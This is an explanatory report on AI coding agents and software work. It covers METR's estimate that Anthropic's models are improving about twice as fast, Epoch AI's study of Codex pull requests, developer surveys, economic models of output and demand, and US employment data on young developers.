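Anthropic's main product is its models, so one measure of its useful output is how fast they improve. METR studied this between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

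The published part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, which let it include models the company never released. It then divided the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 by the rate before. For example, if the best score had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9.

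METR's main result is a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is spread along the scale. For instance, if a point near the top represents only 60% as much progress as one lower down, the 19 points in the example are worth 11.4, and the ratio falls to 1.1. METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across its alternative analyses, most of which fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4.

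METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on a factor of 2, but would not have been surprised by one nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate shows how little the count of lines reveals about progress:

| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer per day, third quarter of 2026 | over 45 | the average in 2024 |
| Staff's own sense of their speed, October 2026 | about 12 | working without the best internal model |
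| Rate at which models improve, since October 2025 | about 1.9 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

The figure of 12 comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, in which staff answered with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

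However, the figures of 12 and 1.9 may both be roughly right. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. But each experiment still has to wait for computing time, and many ideas don't work.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument goes like this:

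1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute (the computing power used to train them). If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to √(work × compute). With the same compute, doubling progress takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
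3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work has to keep growing. After several months it may need to be about ten times the old level.

Ten is close to what the staff reported, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the second step assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than usual.

### What else could have sped up the models

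METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic had also gone through a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster by comparison.

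Growth in compute for experiments is a stronger rival explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to work^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers get four times as much done, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.1, or by a factor of 4 if compute for experiments also quadruples. Counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

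Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI still caused the acceleration indirectly. But a company that got the same tools without the extra compute would gain much less.

The pace of progress can also nearly double without much help from AI, perhaps because of a new training method. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code until early 2025, so AI-written code can't explain that change. The arrival of reasoning models doesn't explain the new doubling, though, because METR's earlier period starts in March 2024 and already includes almost all of the faster growth.

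Readers can't settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, METR reports, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up its competitors. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Claude, and its future access to companies may depend on good relations with them. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

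Anthropic has some incentive to report lower figures, because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

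The same company can have a reason to report a high number to investors and a low one to people who worry about safety. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### More than a day's work in a day

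OpenAI develops its coding agent Codex in a public repository, so outsiders can study its engineers' work. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read each pull request's description and a sample of its changes. Each model estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided the hours evenly among the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each contributor's hours for each day. If a contributor's total for one day is 30 hours, an unaided engineer could not have made those changes in a day.

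| Quarter | Working days in the data | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 2.0% in the first row represents only two days, so the last three rows show the trend better. Between the end of 2025 and spring 2026, the share of days with at least 24 hours of estimated work rose about eightfold. On three-quarters of days, though, the estimate was still below 12 hours.

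The estimates are weak because nobody timed an engineer doing any of this work by hand. The three models ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains only 12, which a person can do. Giving the models more time to reason changed their estimates little on a sample of 20 pull requests, but all three could still be wrong in the same direction.

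If the estimates were always too high by the same factor, the upward trend would probably remain. But the error may have grown. The models had to estimate the time for the exact change merged, including any unnecessary code. Agents tend to write verbose code, so as they wrote more of the repository, the estimates may have risen faster than the amount of useful work.

Even perfect estimates would overstate the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or found a simpler solution. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper bound.

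### Use and trust among ordinary developers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs an annual survey that reaches people outside the AI companies. The 2025 survey collected 49,009 responses from 166 countries between 29 May and 23 June, according to ADTmag (2026). In total, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. About 47% used them daily, 18% weekly, and 14% monthly or less often, while 5.3% planned to use them but had not started.

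However, the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI's answers fell from 43% to 33% in a year, the main finding of Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). According to The Decoder, most also said they spent more time than expected fixing AI-generated code, often because it was almost right. This doesn't mean they lost time overall, since a developer who expected to spend 10 minutes on repairs and spent 30 may still have saved an hour.

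Developers can also use AI heavily without trusting it much, since checking a function is often quicker than writing it. Individual developers may not have lost trust, because the people who started using AI that year may have been more sceptical than those who started earlier.

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that survey respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. The survey also closed when interactive agents had only recently begun to spread, so its figures on trust are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. AI use has since grown heavier, at least among people who chose an agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool.

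### What heavy users think they gain

METR's survey, published in May 2026, covers newer tools and has more precise questions. Between February and April, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked about the value of their work, because AI can draw people towards tasks that weren't worth doing before. It asked this in three ways: how long respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them, all working without AI, their team would have to hire instead, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

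The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Two of the questions should have given similar results but did not, which suggests that many people had no firm figure in mind.

Respondents also estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They recalled the 2025 figure a year later, and it covers a period when developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI but were slower.

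The sample leans towards people who like to talk about AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large gain, but nobody had to pay, and some offered more than their entire estimated salary. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers refused to work without AI, which is better evidence that they value the tools because they gave up paid work.

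METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

It also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could find published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gain.

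## What economic theory predicts for output and jobs

On GitHub and inside firms, finished work has grown much more slowly than the amount of code. Economists' standard explanation is that a slow stage of production limits how much a fast one can add. The same reasoning also gives a rough forecast for jobs when combined with an estimate of how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper.

### Speeding up half of a job

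Suppose a developer at the ticket company spends four hours a day writing code and four on other work, such as settling requirements and reviewing colleagues' changes. An agent makes the coding three times as fast, and each feature still needs the same amount of code and other work.

1. The coding that used to take four hours now takes 1 hour 20 minutes.
2. The other work still takes four hours, so the old day's output takes 5 hours 20 minutes.
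3. In a full eight-hour day, the developer finishes 8 / 5.33 = 1.5 times as much as before.

Even if coding took no time at all, the other work would still take four hours, so output could at most double. If β is the share of time that went to coding before AI and g is the coding speed-up, output grows by a factor of

U = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

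The law assumes that code can't replace any of the other work, but sometimes it can. Instead of arguing for two days about two designs for ticket transfers, a team with an agent can build both and try them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily this happens. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon study, gave a more general formula in a July 2026 note:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

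The formula assumes that people divide their time between coding and other work in the way that gets the most done. If σ is 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

With β = 0.5, g = 3 and σ = 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues estimated from GitHub data, the calculation goes like this:

1. 3^(−0.75) is about 0.44.
2. Half of that plus 0.5 is about 0.72.
3. 0.72^(−1.33) is about 1.55.

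The developer finishes 55% more work. Coding now takes 2.4 hours of the day and other work takes 5.6, because most of the saved time is best spent on the slower, non-coding work.

| Coding speed-up | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.03 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.52 | 4.00 | no limit |

The limit of 2.52 applies only if developers can move all their coding time to other work. Demirer and colleagues prove that the gain stays finite whenever σ is below 1, but their proof keeps the human effort at later stages fixed. Under that assumption, the numbers above give a limit of 1.26. Real firms are probably between these limits, since the firms Chen and Stratton studied had shifted some labour from coding to review but couldn't easily find reviewers who knew the code.

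The limit also depends heavily on β. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a 2019 paper that found developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. With σ at 0.25, the limit is 1.13 if β is 9% and 3.5 if β is 61%.

### Conflicting evidence on the bottleneck

Kwa used the formula to work out what would have to be true if engineers at Anthropic really produced eight times as much code as before. Engineers write that much more only if code is quick to produce and the extra code is still worth having. If σ were 0 and β were 0.5, total code could at most double, because engineers could at most double the other work that has to go with it. If σ were 0.25 instead, an eightfold increase would require coding to be about 270 times as fast, and coding would then take up only 1.5%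 of working time.

Kwa finds even a 23-fold speed-up hard to believe and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. The note's central estimate is that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

This conflicts with the estimate from GitHub, but the two may not measure quite the same thing. Demirer and colleagues' σ applies to each step from one stage to the next, such as from commits to pull requests, while Kwa's applies to coding versus everything else in a researcher's job.

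The eightfold figure may also overstate the increase in useful code. Agents write wordy code, and people use them to build things they would not have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa has seen colleagues at METR make a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times, in which case Kwa's argument fails. The formula supports this, because with 2.5 times as much code, a σ of 0.25 requires only a sixfold coding speed-up, and output rises by a factor of about 1.9.

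Small gains outside coding matter a lot when σ is low. In the ticket company example, making the non-coding work 1.3 times as fast raises U from 1.55 to 1.85, the same increase as doubling the coding speed-up from 3 to 6.

### From output to jobs

If each developer finishes 55% more, a company can make the same software with 35% fewer hours of work. Whether it needs fewer developers depends on how much more software its customers want at a lower price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, sets out the reasoning for cloth, and it works the same way for software:

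1. If labour is the only cost and competition keeps prices in line with costs, the price falls to 1/U of its old level.
2. Demand grows by a factor of U^ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. An ε of 1.5 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1.5%.
3. Each unit of software needs 1/U as much labour as before, so the total demand for labour changes by a factor of U^ε / U, or U^(ε−1).

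| Output per developer | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | −20% | no change | +25% |
| 2.52 times | −37% | no change | +59% |

Jobs grow if ε is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. A larger productivity gain makes the change bigger in either direction, so we can't predict whether employment will rise or fall just from how much coding agents improve. The case with ε above 1 is often called the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal.

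The prediction for jobs depends heavily on the assumption about costs. Suppose labour is only half the cost of providing a piece of software, and the rest goes on servers, marketing and support. A 55% gain in output per developer then lowers the price by 18% instead of 35%. With ε at 1.5, sales rise by 34%, and the company needs 14% fewer developers instead of 25% more. Jobs grow only if ε is above roughly 2. The price also falls less, with the same effect on jobs, if firms keep part of the saving as profit or spend it on computing for their agents.

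A single company's experience isn't a good guide to ε for the whole market. If the ticket company cuts its prices and hires more developers, some of its new customers may come from a rival that is now laying people off. Raymond and Dillon make this point about their own results, which compare firms and so can't show the effect on total employment.

### How much more software people would buy

*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) reports that US software output has grown by about 9.3% a year after adjusting for prices. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Because total output grew faster than output per developer, the number of developers rose. Bessen sees this as evidence of elastic demand, though the period since 2022 is too short to be more than suggestive.

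These figures don't determine ε. From 2003 to 2025, output per developer grew by about 4.3% a year. If falling prices caused all the growth in output, ε would be about 2.1. But people also bought smartphones and companies moved their business online, which would have increased demand for software even at the old prices. If those changes alone would have raised output by 5% a year, ε would be just below 1. Separating the two effects would require a change in software prices unrelated to demand.

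Older industries show that ε can change. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, so employment more than tripled. Employment also grew for decades in steel and car manufacturing while productivity rose quickly. Employment in these industries later fell. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Foreign trade caused part of this decline, but in Bessen's view technology and changes in demand caused most of it.

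Bessen's explanation is that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, many people couldn't afford a second set of clothes, so they bought much more when the price fell. Once they had plenty of clothes and curtains, further price cuts increased sales only a little. Elasticity therefore falls as a product gets cheaper, and an industry can gain jobs for a century before losing them.

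Examples from office work are less encouraging. An April 2026 article in Fortune reports that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe software is still far from that point. They contrast it with food, since people can eat only so much, and note that a modern car runs on roughly a hundred million lines of code. In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Seldo (2026) points to the bad websites of dentists, schools and government offices, and to small businesses that run on a spreadsheet and a group chat. These customers would presumably buy better software if it cost less.

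Phone apps may be different. In the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, the number of new apps had risen moderately overall, but their total use had not. Many apps are already free, so lower development costs can't make them cheaper. ε is therefore probably higher for software that businesses need and can't yet afford than for another app on a phone that already has many. This is a guess based on where unmet needs seem to be.

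### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI won't replace software engineers however good it gets at writing code. They divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, integration and maintenance. AI has already greatly reduced the work in the middle layer. Engineers now spend their time specifying what to build, checking and taking responsibility for the result, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both.

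Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep making the decisions about software because companies compete on those decisions. Once every ticket company can have an agent choose the layout of its checkout page, a good layout no longer sets one company apart, so managers spend their time on harder choices. Software also keeps getting more complex, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not foresee these choices running out.

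For delivery, the argument is that today's agents are too unreliable for a team to ship important code that nobody has checked. Even if agents become reliable enough, society can use liability law and professional norms to keep people accountable. Engineers would then supervise agents much as crane operators supervise a machine that does the lifting.

In Kwa's formula, this means that 1−β stays large and that AI speeds up that part of the work only modestly. By July, Narayanan was showing the outer layers as growing. Fortune (2026) describes a slide from his talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, with two hamburgers whose buns stand for deciding and delivering. In the hamburger that represents work with AI, the meat is smaller and the buns are larger. The formula predicts this growth in the outer layers when σ is below 1. In the ticket company example, the share of the day spent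 on other work rises from 50% to 70%.

The argument is a strong explanation of why productivity has risen so much less than the amount of code, but it is weaker as a forecast for three reasons.

The middle layer could still shrink, because Narayanan and Kapoor count design as part of execution, and agents still design programs worse than they code them. They say that instant, perfect execution would change little from here. With σ at 0.25 and β at 0.5, it would raise output by another 24% if coding is already ten times as fast, which roughly supports their claim. If coding is only three times as fast, output would rise by 62%.

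Being accountable for code also takes less time than checking it. The law can require an engineer to answer for a change to a payment system without requiring them to read every line. If automated checks became reliable enough, one person might sign off on the work of fifty AI agents.

The forecast for jobs also depends on ε. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers are hard to replace and that cheaper software will therefore increase demand for them. But being hard to replace (a low σ) only limits how much output each engineer can add. If ε were 0.5, employment could still fall by up to 37% in the example. They cite the enormous growth in software since 1950 as evidence that demand is elastic, but that growth also had other causes, such as cheaper computers.

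### If agents take over the other stages too

Seldo agrees that working out what people want can't be automated, but expects agents to take over everything after that. Agents are still mediocre at reviewing, testing and running software, but Seldo sees nothing inherent in these tasks that would stop them from improving. Seldo admits this is an assumption, but it directly challenges the idea that delivery will resist automation.

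The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument doesn't depend on training a model to be a product manager:

1. AI is advancing fastest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics it has solved famous problems without being able to ask important new questions.
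2. Much of AI research has this form, because a lab can measure whether a new method makes models better.
3. Models that are good at AI research would compress years of progress into one.
4. The resulting models would be better at everything, including work that has no automatic score.

Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, is a recorded conversation about reactions to the essay. Patel concedes that models are still worse than people at almost everything and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of the economy. A reader, Cindy Wu, had objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. Patel answers that useful measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and that past improvements have spread well beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design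 behind today's language models, for translation.

For software jobs, the fourth step is the weakest. General improvements have made models better at work that is hard to score, but they are still worse at it than people after several years of very fast progress in coding. Even a much more capable model would have to wait for customers to react to a new feature.

People who take this possibility seriously disagree widely about timing. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

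These disagreements are mostly about how much work AI leaves to people, rather than about σ or ε. The table keeps σ at 0.25 and assumes, for illustration, that deciding takes up 10% of a developer's time:

| Position | Work AI doesn't speed up | Limit on output per developer | Jobs at that limit, ε = 0.5 | Jobs at that limit, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Deciding and delivering (50%) | 2.5 times | −37% | +59% |
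| Seldo | Deciding (10%) | 21.5 times | −78% | +364% |
| Patel | Eventually none | None | Formula no longer applies | Formula no longer applies |

The +364% figure is not a forecast, because ε would almost certainly fall long before software became that cheap. The second row still shows that the result depends much more on demand once agents can review and deliver code. In the last row, software no longer needs human labour, so higher demand creates no jobs for developers, whatever ε is.

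The change from the second row to the third could be abrupt. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas and Shukla (2026) point out that a firm gains much more from automating the last of a job's twenty tasks than the first, because it needs the worker until every task is automated. One reader of the essay concluded that office workers may become more and more valuable until their value suddenly drops.

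### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat quality as fixed. Imas and Shukla describe a model by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the value of a job's output is the quality of each task multiplied together, so one badly done task lowers the value of the others. Suppose the ticket company's developer divides eight hours equally among deciding, designing, coding and checking. If an agent takes over the coding, each of the other tasks gets 2 hours 40 minutes instead of two hours. If quality rises in proportion to time, the combined quality of those three tasks becomes 2.37 times as high, or (4/3)³. The output would then be worth 19% more even if the agent's code were only half as good as the developer's. An extra 40 minutes of checking probably doesn't make it a third better, but the time an agent saves can improve a product without adding features.

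Kwa's formula also doesn't account well for new tasks. It divides a fixed job into coding and the rest, but developers with agents also take on work that did not exist before, such as writing instructions for the agents. Some of the new software may come from people who aren't developers, such as lawyers or accountants, and U^(ε−1) describes the hours that all people spend making software, including theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that non-developers will make software on a large scale, since people had the same hopes for the programming languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL.

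Adjustment takes time, because severance pay is expensive and departing engineers take their knowledge of the code with them. If the ticket company hires nobody and 10% of its engineers leave each year, cutting their number by 20% takes about two years.

The formulas also have only one kind of worker. Suppose a junior developer spends 80% of the day coding and a senior one 30%. With g at 3 and σ at 0.25, the junior's output rises by a factor of 2.2 and the senior's by only 1.3. That might make juniors better value for their salary. But if seniors have to check everything juniors produce, the extra code adds to the queue, and the company may prefer to give agents to its seniors and hire fewer juniors. Raymond and Dillon found this second pattern after firms adopted Copilot. The fall in hiring was concentrated in junior roles with a lot of coding, even though trials had suggested that beginners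 gain the most speed.

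## Employment, hiring and layoffs

Raymond and Dillon measured junior hiring only at firms that bought Copilot. Evidence on the whole labour market comes from official surveys, payroll records and job adverts. The number of software developers in the United States has probably kept growing, but the number of young developers has fallen.

### How many software developers there are

US statistics distinguish software developers, who design programs as well as write them, from computer programmers, who mostly turn existing designs into code. Testers are counted separately. The same person could be counted in any of these groups, depending on their job title and who fills in the form.

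The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts software developers by surveying employers. *Software Developers salary*, on bls-wages.pages.dev, republishes its numbers for May 2024, and *Software Developers*, on officeblues.pages.dev, republishes those for May 2025. The Census Bureau surveys households, so its numbers, which Data USA's *Software developers* republishes, also include self-employed people. Bessen gives the most recent count, for February 2026, and calls it a record.

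| Count | Date | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Data USA (households) | 2018 | 1.15 million |
| Data USA (households) | 2024 | 2.02 million |
| BLS (employers) | May 2024 | 1.65 million |
| BLS (employers) | May 2025 | 1.69 million |
| Bessen | February 2026 | 2.5 million |

The counts also differ on recent growth. Bessen reports that the number of developers has grown by over 400,000 since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or more than 5% a year. The employer survey shows 2% growth in the year to May 2025. IntuitionLabs (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that the number of developers fell by 0.3% between 2023 and 2025 and the number of programmers by 27.5%.

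The steep fall among programmers started from a small base, since there were only about a fifth as many programmers as developers in 2022. When someone's title changes from programmer to developer, one count falls and the other rises, even though the work is the same. None of the counts shows a collapse in the number of developers, who made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021 (Lemire, 2026, *The data does not show mass unemployment*).

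### Pay, job adverts and unemployment

The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, according to BLS. The average was higher, at $148,100, because some developers earn a great deal. That average was up 11% from May 2022, when it was $132,930, according to BLS's *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). Average pay across all US jobs rose slightly faster over the same period, by 13%, to the $69,770 reported in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). On average, developers still earn more than twice as much as US workers overall.

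Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports figures from the job site Indeed showing that adverts for software developers peaked in 2022 and then fell steeply. In February 2025 they were about 37% below their pre-pandemic level. By October 2026 they had risen almost 15%, while adverts for all jobs fell 7%, but they were still about 27.5% below the pre-pandemic level.

Employment can grow while adverts are scarce if fewer people leave their jobs, and departures have fallen across the US labour market since 2022. This suits people who already have a job but makes it harder to find a first one. The recovery in adverts has also favoured experienced people, since senior roles made up 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

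Unemployment has not risen more in the jobs that AI could affect most. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at a Stanford policy institute, compares occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Among recent graduates of all subjects, the unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

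The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that combined employment of software developers and testers will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, but a ten-year forecast deserves little weight here because the field's tools change every few months.

### Slower growth among people who code

Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, avoid the problem of job titles by grouping occupations by how important programming is to the work. They use a government database that rates this importance from 1 to 5, and count everyone in an occupation rated above 2.76 as a coder. They also include software developers, whom the database does not rate. The group covers programmers, developers, web developers, database administrators and some scientists, about 3.7% of US workers.

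The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year from 2015 until ChatGPT appeared, and by about 1% a year afterwards. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from 6.1% a year to roughly zero.

Those industries might simply have had a bad few years. Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, test this as follows:

1. They calculate how fast each industry's other employment grew.
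2. They average those growth rates, giving more weight to industries that employ more coders. The result is how fast the number of coders would have grown if every industry had kept the same mix of staff.
3. They subtract this from the actual growth. What remains is a change specific to coders.

If ticket companies expand their other staff by 3% and their coders by 1%, weak ticket sales can't explain the two-point gap, because they should have slowed all hiring. With a correction for such industry-wide slowdowns, the number of coders is still growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

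The test helps rule out explanations that affect whole industries, such as a fall in demand for online services. It is less useful for ruling out anything that makes developers in particular less attractive to employ. A firm that had hired too many developers during the pandemic, but not too many accountants, would produce the same result as a firm that had replaced developers with AI.

### Young workers in the payroll records

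*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looks at age as well as occupation, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The first version came out in August 2025 and the latest a year later.

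The study sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over each task in a job. Systems software developers, customer service staff and accountants are in the most exposed fifth, and health aides are in the least exposed.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three fifths grew by 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and overall employment in the sample grew.

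Employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives nearly the same percentage but dates the fall "from 2024", probably by mistake. Late 2022 was close to the peak of a hiring boom, so part of the fall may be a return to normal. The number of older developers held steady or grew.

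The gap also varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether Claude's users hand over whole tasks or work through them with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of such use. There was no similar fall where users mostly work with the model. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously affect those occupations more than others.

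### How well the payroll result holds up

Young people in jobs exposed to AI may happen to work at struggling firms that are cutting all hiring. To rule out this explanation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. The comparison shows a gap if a ticket company stops hiring young developers but keeps hiring young box-office staff, and no gap if it stops hiring both.

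These within-firm results have weakened. In August 2025, the estimated fall for young workers was about 11% in the most exposed fifth and 10% in the next. With the same rules for choosing firms, the latest data give 5% and 12%, and the 5% is no longer statistically significant. By then, the team had improved how it matches job titles to occupations and fills in missing titles. Looser rules for choosing firms raise the first figure to about 7%, which is statistically significant. The earlier versions led with the within-firm estimates, while the latest leads with the simpler 19% gap, which does not adjust for conditions at each firm.

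ADP's clients are also not typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, they nearly match, at 23 and 21 points. The payroll result is therefore more credible for the kinds of firms that employ many developers than for the whole economy.

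### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The number of developers aged 22 to 25 can fall by 20% without any layoffs, because people leave this group every year by turning 26. Suppose the ticket company hires five developers a year at 22 and keeps them all, so that it always has 20 in the age group. If it then hires only four a year, it will have 16 after four years, a fall of 20%.

The payroll records fit this pattern. Since 2022 the share of young workers leaving their firms has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, while a gap in hiring has opened between the two groups. Pay has adjusted little, though the records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software, and cover only base salary.

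*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025), a study of US résumés and job adverts, also found that fewer people entered junior roles at firms that adopted generative AI. The study attributes this to "slower hiring rather than increased separations", as quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor. Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study similarly found less junior hiring and no detectable change in departures.

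As in other comparisons of adopters, the timing of adoption may depend on a company's existing plans. A company that has decided to employ fewer junior staff may buy AI tools as part of that plan, which would then explain both the adoption and the fall in junior employment.

Other firm-level results are milder. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents. SIEPR describes a study in which employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI, though growing firms may also have more money to spend on it. One study, of unemployment claims in California, did find suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed jobs.

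### What else changed around 2022

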